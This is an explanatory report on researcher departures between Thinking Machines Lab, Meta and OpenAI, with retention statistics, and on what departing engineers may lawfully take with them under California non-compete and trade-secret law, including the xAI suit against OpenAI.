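Six people held the title *co-founder* at Thinking Machines Lab. The page *Thinking Machines*, by the investor Lightspeed, lists Mira Murati, John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. Another stored copy of the page lists only Murati, so the count can depend on when someone looked. *Founding member* is a looser term that usually covers everyone in the team of 29 that the company announced in February 2025.

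Counts of where those 29 came from also differ. Goldman found at least seven former OpenAI employees among them, while a Weights & Biases article published a day later put the number at 21. Both can be right, since Goldman gave only a minimum.

### From the refused offer to the autumn of 2026

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered to buy Thinking Machines Lab. Murati refused, and Zuckerberg spent the following weeks approaching the company's staff. Most later accounts draw on one Wall Street Journal report, *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025), and some distort the story. The Next Web puts the purchase offer at about $1 billion, but the Journal gives that figure for Tulloch's pay package. A bid that low would also have been odd for a company that investors valued at about $12 billion that summer. NDTV's *What Meta Did After Mira Murati Rejected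 Mark Zuckerberg's Offer* quotes Murati as saying that nobody had accepted Meta's offers, but Wired wrote that sentence.

Tulloch did join Meta that October. The Journal also reported this news, and a company spokesperson confirmed his departure to the newspaper, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report. *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a later Journal report, says Tulloch had previously spent 11 years at Meta before leaving for OpenAI in 2023.

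On 14 January 2026 OpenAI announced that Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team, were returning. Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reportedly also leaving Thinking Machines, Guy for OpenAI. Zoph's departure could be classified as a dismissal, a resignation or a case of poaching, depending on the account. Kahn and Goldman recount that Murati reportedly told staff that Thinking Machines had dismissed him. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote that the hiring had been in the works for weeks and that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he might leave.

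In March, Joshua Gross, the engineer who had built Tinker, joined Meta, and Devendra Chaplot joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. By 21 April, The Next Web counted five founding members at Meta. In late July, Weng stepped down, saying her health could no longer sustain the workload. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that she was returning (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*).

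Several of these people soon moved again. Zoph was leaving OpenAI by June and became a vice president of research at Google DeepMind in August, according to Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026). Metz moved from OpenAI to Meta the same month. In September, Tulloch announced that he was leaving Meta, after waiting for the company to launch its new models and assistant, as Albergotti reported.

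At least six of the nine people named here as leaving Thinking Machines Lab returned to a former employer. Tulloch and Gross went back to Meta, and Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Weng went back to OpenAI. A start-up that recruits its first team from large laboratories risks losing people this way, because their former employers already know what they can do.

### Why the totals differ

In April, The Next Web counted nine founding members who had left: five for Meta, three for OpenAI and one for xAI. It concluded that the company had lost "the majority of the team it was built around", but nine of the 29 founding members is 31%. Three of the six co-founders had left by then. Weng's departure in July made that a majority of the co-founders, but there is no evidence that most of the whole founding team ever left.

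The article also names only two of the five people at Meta, Tulloch and Gross, so nobody can check whether the other three were on the February 2025 list or whether Meta approached them.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* called Weng the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Six weeks later, the Journal report that 杨 summarised called Tulloch the third co-founder to announce a departure recently. The later count is lower because Axios counted exits from Thinking Machines Lab, while the Journal counted exits from OpenAI and Meta, where the co-founders had gone next.

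The figures available for the two companies give quite different answers to similar questions:

| What to count | Answer |
|---|---|
| Founding members who had gone to Meta by 21 April 2026 | 5 |
| Co-founders who had gone directly to Meta | 1 (Tulloch) |
| Named people who had gone from Meta to Thinking Machines Lab between November 2025 and April 2026 | 2 (Soumith Chintala and Wang) |
| Gross flow between the two companies, from these figures | 7 |
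| Net flow towards Meta, from these figures | 3 |
| Co-founders who had left for any employer by the end of July 2026 | 4 of 6 |
| Co-founders working at Meta at the end of August 2026 | 2 (Tulloch and Metz) |

Metz doesn't count as a direct move between the two companies because he went to OpenAI before Meta. A count of the founding members employed by Meta would include him and, from the autumn, exclude Tulloch.

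### People who came from Meta

The best-known person to move from Meta to Thinking Machines Lab is Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of PyTorch who, like Wang, had worked at FAIR. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* dates his move to November 2025, a month after Tulloch left the company for Meta. In January, Chintala replaced Zoph, a co-founder, as chief technology officer. Murati announced Zoph's departure and Chintala's appointment in the same post, according to Outlook Business' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab takes talent hit*.

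Other staff had worked at Meta earlier in their careers. Goldman mentions former Meta researchers among the original 29, and TBPN Digest's *Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab with stacked OpenAI alumni team* (2025) includes Alex Gartrell. Former Meta employees didn't necessarily come straight from Meta, though, and Tulloch and Gross had both worked at OpenAI as well. Counting everyone who had ever worked at Meta therefore gives a higher total than counting only direct moves.

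Chintala and Wang are the arrivals whose names are public, but there may be others. Thinking Machines Lab has no staff list on its main page. The company had 29 people at its launch and about 50 the following summer, and Built In's company profile lists 91. To grow from 29 to 91, it had to hire 62 people, plus a replacement for everyone who left.

If even four of those other hires came from Meta, six people would have moved to Thinking Machines Lab and five to Meta, reversing the net flow. The count of five may also be too low, since The Next Web counted only founding members and Meta could have hired some of the later staff. The public evidence doesn't show which company gained more people from the other.

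### Five people in two very different companies

Nobody has published a reliable headcount for Thinking Machines Lab. Andreessen Horowitz's job board lists 11 to 50 employees but also advertises 48 open jobs there, which suggests someone entered the range early and never updated it. Accel's job board lists 51 to 200 employees.

If Thinking Machines Lab has 130 people, which is within Accel's range, five departures would be 3.8% of its staff. They would be 10% of a staff of 50. If Meta has 3,000 people working on AI, a round number used for illustration, five departures would be 0.17% of them. At that size, Meta could lose five people a month for a year, hire nobody, and still have 98% of its AI staff.

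Company size also affects how many people move in each direction. If 1% of each company's staff moved to the other, 30 people would go from Meta to Thinking Machines Lab and one would go the other way. A net flow of three people to Meta would therefore be remarkable if the count were complete.

The effect of a departure also depends on who leaves. A company of 130 might have only two or three people who understand how its training system fits together, and losing one of them could delay everyone else's work. Axios makes the related point that research teams rely on trust and on knowledge that builds up over years of working together.

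### Retention rates

The Next Web reports that OpenAI retains 67% of its researchers and Google DeepMind 78%, but it doesn't say who collected the figures or what period they cover. The figures match those in a 2025 report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles. SignalFire measured the share of new hires still at a company after two years, and put Meta at 64%.

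These rates give a rough idea of ordinary turnover. Meta's 64% is equivalent to losing 20% of the group each year (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), and DeepMind's 78% to losing about 12%. At those rates, a company of 130 would lose 13 to 22 people in ten months, and a company of 91 would lose 9 to 15.

The press reported eleven or twelve departures from Thinking Machines Lab between October 2025 and July 2026. The count is uncertain because O'Connell might be one of the three unnamed people at Meta. Other employees may have left without coverage, but the reported number was unremarkable for an AI company of this size.

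The founding team's retention was somewhat worse than Meta's. At Meta's rate, about 22 of its 29 members would have remained after 14 months. If the nine people The Next Web reported as leaving all belonged to that team, at most 20 remained. The difference of two people could easily be chance.

If the six co-founders had left at Meta's rate, between four and five would have remained after 17 months, but only Murati and Schulman did. Founders get more offers than most employees, and six people are a very small sample, but ordinary turnover doesn't explain this loss well.

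SignalFire's figures describe new hires at much larger companies, so the comparison is rough. No one has published a retention rate for the whole staff of Thinking Machines Lab.

### Who gets into the count

Reporters cover people whose names readers recognise, so counts based on press reports include many co-founders and few engineers. Coverage also depends on someone noticing the move. An X account that tracks industry moves posted about Metz's new job, and Fried then confirmed it with a source. Wang's move, which neither company appears to have announced, could easily have gone unreported. According to Axios, more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and hardly any of them can have been the subject of a news story.

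Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) shows how a few well-known departures can give a misleading impression of a laboratory's retention. It appeared after Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the network design behind most language models, left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, left for Anthropic. Yet in SignalFire's data from the year before, Google DeepMind had kept more of its new hires than OpenAI or Meta. Losing two famous researchers hurts a laboratory, but it barely changes the retention rate of a large staff.

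Online profiles cover many more ordinary employees, but some people don't keep one, and others update theirs months late. Wang's homepage still lists Meta, so a program that relied on it would count Wang as retained. Someone who leaves for a secret start-up or a long break may keep the old job listed, which makes retention look better than it is. Programs that match people by name can also mix up people who share one, such as the five researchers called Weiyao Wang.

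Press counts for these two companies are likely to miss more of the arrivals at Thinking Machines Lab than of the co-founders' departures. A founder's move to a rival will almost certainly be counted, but an engineer who quietly joins a start-up may not be.

### Meta's reorganisation and its own losses

Meta was also losing people and cutting jobs while it recruited from Thinking Machines Lab. The deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, in June 2025, cost Meta $14.3 billion and gave it 49% of Scale AI, without voting rights. Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, took charge of applied research and products, according to The Decoder's *Meta founds Superintelligence Labs with top acquisitions from OpenAI and Google*.

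By August Meta had divided the new organisation into four parts. The TBD Lab, under Alexandr Wang, worked on large language models, FAIR continued with basic research, and the other two handled products and computing infrastructure. Meta also dissolved the team that had built its Llama language models, after a lukewarm reception for Llama 4. In October it cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and the AI infrastructure groups. By the following April it had hired five founding members of Thinking Machines Lab.

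Yann LeCun left Meta in November, after the company asked him to report to Alexandr Wang. He then raised $1 billion for AMI Labs, a new company in Paris, and drew almost all of its founding team from Meta's AI research staff, according to The Next Web. Thinking Machines Lab was therefore one of at least two start-ups hiring from the same group of researchers.

In April 2026 Meta planned to lay off a further 8,000 people, starting on 20 May. The cuts were mostly in other areas, such as virtual reality, sales and recruiting, and were meant to free money for AI. Some of the researchers Meta had recruited at great expense also left quickly, a few of them for OpenAI. That October Meta ended an arrangement with Virtue AI, an AI security start-up. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that it "didn't work out as planned".

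FAIR, where Wang had worked, was among the groups that lost jobs, but no source connects the cuts with Wang's departure six months later.

### Whether departures mean trouble

A run of departures does not necessarily mean that a laboratory is failing. Thinking Machines Lab lost two co-founders in a day in January 2026, and in March it lost Gross, who had built Tinker, then its only product. The lab still previewed its first model in May, released four more by the end of November, and kept Tinker going.

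Meta's record is similar. After the job cuts and LeCun's exit, it released Muse Spark in April 2026 and put it into the assistant on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its smart glasses, then released more models over the summer. In September it launched the open-source family that Tulloch had stayed to finish, along with an agent that can send emails and shop online for users. The Journal report that 杨 summarised described Meta's recent models as competitive and mentioned a very cheap coding agent.

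These releases show that the departures did not leave the companies unable to build models. They are weaker evidence about whether the departures slowed the work or made it worse, because the people who left may have done much of the groundwork for the first models, and nobody can compare the results with what the full teams would have produced. The Inkling 2 models are better evidence for Thinking Machines Lab, because they came out at least seven months after most of the known departures and were much better than the first generation.

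Departures are also common at laboratories that are doing well. Google lost Shazeer and Jumper in June, and in August its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to found a start-up. OpenAI rehired Zoph and Metz in January and lost both again within eight months. If strong and weak laboratories both lose well-known researchers, a single departure is weak evidence of how a laboratory is doing.

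People may leave because a project has gone well. Tulloch waited for a launch before leaving Meta, so his exit coincided with a success. In a simple count, it would look the same as a resignation in the middle of a failing project.

The loss of four co-founders in ten months is stronger evidence of some difficulty, and Kahn and Goldman suggest what it might have been in January. New laboratories had trouble getting enough chips, and Thinking Machines Lab had only one product on sale. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines Lab's staff described frustration over the product plans, but thought that money mattered more and that the company had recently settled the product questions. The company's agreement with Nvidia in March and its own models in the summer then partly addressed the shortages of chips and products. Weng left after both developments and gave an unrelated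 reason.

Departures can also cause new problems. Investors dislike seeing founders leave, and the same researcher suggested that OpenAI may have hired the three in January partly to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising. Talks at a valuation of about $50 billion failed that winter, although no source shows that the departures were the reason.

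## What a departing engineer may take along

An engineer who changes jobs may freely use some of the experience they bring, but some of it still belongs to the old employer. There is no public record of a dispute over Wang's move, and the engineer in the four test cases below is invented.

### Four kinds of knowledge

*Published knowledge* is whatever outsiders can look up. For SAM 3D this covers a lot, because Chen and colleagues described the model's design and training stages and promised to release the code, weights, a demonstration and the test set. A former team member who explains the published training method at a new company reveals nothing that isn't already in the paper.

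*General skill* is what a competent person in the field could use at any employer, such as writing code that runs on many graphics chips or designing a fair test. The old employer doesn't own the skill, even if it paid for the engineer's practice.

*Tacit know-how* is knowledge that people have trouble putting into words. Someone who has watched hundreds of training runs may sense that one is going wrong before it is obvious from the numbers. This knowledge moves between companies mostly when people do, which is one reason companies hire experienced engineers as well as reading their papers.

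A *trade secret* is information valuable because others don't know it, and which its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. SAM 3D could involve several. The releases that Chen and colleagues list don't include the shapes and choices that workers produced for training. The workers graded shapes by a rubric that the team kept revising, and the old versions and the reasons for changing them may be unpublished. Failed experiments may also be unpublished, since papers mostly report what worked. But unpublished information isn't automatically a trade secret. A grading rule that any specialist would think of probably wouldn't qualify.

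Tacit know-how has no legal category of its own, and in practice most of it probably counts as skill. A growing number of courts require a company suing over a trade secret to identify the secret with "sufficient particularity", according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. A company can do that for a labelling manual but would struggle to do it for an engineer's sense that a training run is about to fail.

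### Non-compete clauses in California

Meta and Thinking Machines Lab are both headquartered in California. The public record of the move doesn't include Wang's work location or contract terms, so other rules may have applied.

A non-compete clause is a promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. Most American states enforce such clauses if the period and the area are reasonable, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). California doesn't, because Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, printed in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), voids any contract to the extent that it keeps someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. The few exceptions mainly concern people who sell a business or leave a partnership.

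The state strengthened the rule in three ways from January 2024:

- Section 16600 now tells courts to read it broadly and to void even narrowly drafted non-competes.
- Section 16600.1 makes it unlawful to put a non-compete in an employment contract at all, as Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) shows. Employers also had to tell current and former staff about void clauses in existing agreements, with a deadline of 14 February 2024 (Devitt, Costello and O'Donnell, *California Doubles Down on its Noncompete Prohibition*, 2024).
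- Section 16600.5 makes void clauses unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed them, according to the text in CaseMine's *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 16600.5*. This is meant to help people who come to California with a non-compete from elsewhere, although a court in another state might apply its own law.

A guide by Vaquill AI (2026) lists section 16608 as a further change for 2026. The section deals with "stay-or-pay" terms, which require staff to repay money if they leave early.

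Section 16600 protects people after they leave. It doesn't cancel the duties they owe an employer while they still work there, as the human-resources association SHRM explains.

### Trade-secret law and "inevitable disclosure"

Employers have sometimes tried to use trade-secret law to get the effect of a non-compete. Under the doctrine of *inevitable disclosure*, a court may block a move in advance on the grounds that someone who knows a company's secrets can't help using them in a similar job at a rival. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in 1995 in PepsiCo v. Redmond. Mondaq's *How Far Can Employers Go To Protect Their Trade Secrets* contrasts that decision with the California cases.

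The leading California case involved Douglas Whyte, a vice-president of sales at Schlage Lock who handled its account with The Home Depot and left for Kwikset, a direct competitor. In September 2002 a state appeals court rejected the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, in what FindLaw calls the first published California decision to do so. The court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete. According to LexPlug's *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company*, a company has to show actual or threatened misappropriation to get an order against a former employee. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), another California court held that possessing a trade secret without using it isn't misappropriation.

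A company can also sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It has to prove that it had a trade secret and took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used the secret. California's statute has a similar definition. The federal act doesn't let a judge forbid someone from taking a job, and any conditions the judge places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

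Neither law treats independent invention or reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it) as improper in itself, but contracts complicate this. According to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, it is an open question whether extracting a model's outputs on a large scale, against the terms of service, is still lawful reverse engineering.

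### Four invented cases

Suppose an engineer leaves company A, where they built a 3D reconstruction model, for company B in San Francisco.

**Repeating a published recipe.** Trade secret law allows the engineer to suggest that B train its model in the stages A described in a paper, because publication ended the secrecy. A could still hold a patent on the method or copyright in its code. The engineer also can't share details of the recipe that the paper left out. If the recipe works only with a setting that A never published, that setting could itself be a trade secret.

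**Remembering that an unpublished method failed.** A spent three months on a training method that didn't work, and now a colleague at B proposes trying it. Lawyers call knowledge of what doesn't work *negative know-how*. The official commentary on the model statute that California adopted says a trade secret can include the results of long, expensive research showing that a process won't work. Such results can be a trade secret even if the engineer carries them only in memory.

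The engineer may still use ordinary judgement. Explaining why methods of this type tend to be unstable is general skill, because other specialists could do the same. Describing A's experiment and its settings is much riskier. Steering B away from the method without giving a reason might count as using the secret, but A would have trouble proving it, because there is little evidence when B never runs the experiment. Some results of this kind are public, such as the finding about geometric losses in the SAM 3D paper, and anyone may repeat them.

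**Copying a file.** On the last day at A, the engineer uploads the labelling manual to a personal account. This is the clearest mistake of the four cases. If the manual is a trade secret, taking it against A's rules is probably improper acquisition, even if the engineer never opens it again. If it isn't a trade secret, the upload may still breach a confidentiality agreement.

People can also keep files by accident, for instance in a phone backup. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees for allegedly stealing trade secrets, which they deny. In counterclaims filed on 27 November, OpenAI said Apple encourages staff to work on personal devices and accounts, then prevents an orderly separation when they leave, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). Apple called the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own suit.

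**Recruiting former teammates.** A month after starting at B, the engineer calls three former colleagues about jobs. A's contract has a *non-solicitation clause*, which forbids this. Proskauer's *California Business & Professions Code 16600* describes AMN Healthcare v. Aya (2018), in which a California appeals court refused to enforce such a clause against four people who had moved to a rival. They recruited travelling nurses for a living, so the clause stopped them from doing their jobs. It is less certain how far the ruling protects an engineer, though some federal judges have applied it more widely. The calls are probably lawful, but the engineer would have a weaker defence if they recruited colleagues while still employed at A, or used A's confidential pay records to prepare the offers.

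### xAI's suit against OpenAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. The next month it sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information to new jobs there, including source code for its chatbot Grok (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). Eight people had left xAI for OpenAI around the same time. xAI alleged that two of them, including Li, had taken source code, and that an OpenAI recruiter had been in touch with departing staff through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

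Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI file a new version. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," Lin wrote in the order, which the Daily Journal quotes. Lin added that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees.

A court order that xAI won early on had weakened its case against OpenAI. The order barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew the job offer. Because Li never started work there, Beck Reed Riden explains, there was no basis to infer that OpenAI had used anything Li allegedly took.

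The new version added allegations about OpenAI's hiring process, in which Li had given a presentation. Lin dismissed it on 15 June, this time without letting xAI amend it. Lin warned that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable whenever they asked candidates about past projects, a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). At most, the complaint described OpenAI passively receiving information, which isn't misappropriation under the federal act, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

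On 13 July xAI gave notice that it was appealing the dismissal of its trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith to discourage employees from joining a rival (Daily Journal, *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit*, 2026). Courts rarely award fees on that ground. No ruling on the appeal was known as of early December.

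If the suit had gone further, xAI would have had to prove that stolen code ended up in OpenAI's systems. In older software cases, outsiders could sometimes see signs of copying. Autodesk could point to a rival's product with the same odd bugs as its own. In WeRide v. Kun Huang (2019), a new self-driving company showed advanced abilities ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently so fast. In AI, a sudden improvement is weaker evidence, because laboratories often make large gains through their own research.

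### Paid waiting in London

Researchers in Britain can face longer waits. English courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, used six-month non-competes for some staff working on its Gemini models and twelve-month ones for some senior researchers. Staff could stay on the payroll while they waited. Google said it used such clauses selectively.

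A researcher who left in April 2026 under a twelve-month noncompete clause couldn't join a rival until April 2027. Thinking Machines Lab previewed or released all five of its models in the first eight months of that year-long period. Full pay during the wait covers the lost salary, but the researcher returns to a field that has changed a great deal.

### What happened when Michigan allowed non-competes

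*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), by Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, uses a change in Michigan law to test what non-competes do. This is a better test than comparing California with other states, which differ from it in many other ways. Michigan had banned non-competes for decades until 1985, when its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while rewriting the state's antitrust law. The repeal was therefore unlikely to be a response to how often people were changing jobs.

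The researchers followed inventors through patent records and counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. They then compared the change in Michigan after 1985 with the change in states that still didn't enforce non-competes. This comparison removes trends all the states shared. They also allowed for changes in Michigan's car industry.

Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by 8.1% relative to the other states, so they made about nine moves for every ten they would otherwise have made. The effect was larger for inventors with company-specific skills and for those in narrow technical fields. A specialist in 3D reconstruction might resemble the second group.

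Patent records miss people who don't patent and job changes that fall between patents, and engineers in 1980s Michigan had fewer employers competing to hire them than AI researchers do now. The direction of the effect probably applies to AI more than its size does.

### Free movement and protection

One argument for free movement is that employees can ask for better pay or more interesting work only if leaving is a realistic option. New companies benefit too. Thinking Machines Lab drew its founding team largely from OpenAI and would have had trouble starting if those people had first needed to wait a year. Movement also spreads tacit know-how, which papers convey poorly, so fewer laboratories repeat the same mistakes.

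Employers reply that they pay for the mistakes. A company may fund ten research projects to get one that works, and a rival that hires the right engineer can skip much of that cost. If this happens often enough, companies may fund fewer risky projects, publish less of their research or let fewer employees see the whole project. California's courts give this concern some weight. They balance the policy of free movement against an employer's right to protection from unfair competition, according to FindLaw's *Trade Secret Developments in California*.

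Trade-secret law seems a better compromise in principle than non-competes, because it protects particular information and leaves the person free to work. But violations are hard to prove, because a company can see that someone has joined a rival but may never find out whether a result they remembered influenced a model. Employers therefore have some reason to want non-competes, even though these also block people who would have kept every secret.

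Lawyers told Law360 that companies were turning to trade-secret litigation as competition for AI engineers grew (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*). Even an engineer who has taken nothing may hesitate to change jobs if it could mean months of legal bills.

Paid notice at least makes the employer pay for part of the delay. Keeping an engineer with a $480,000 salary idle for six months costs $240,000, so a company has reason to do it only for people whose knowledge it considers valuable. The new employer and the public still lose six months of that person's work, and the Michigan study didn't measure whether stronger protection leads companies to do enough extra research to offset such losses.
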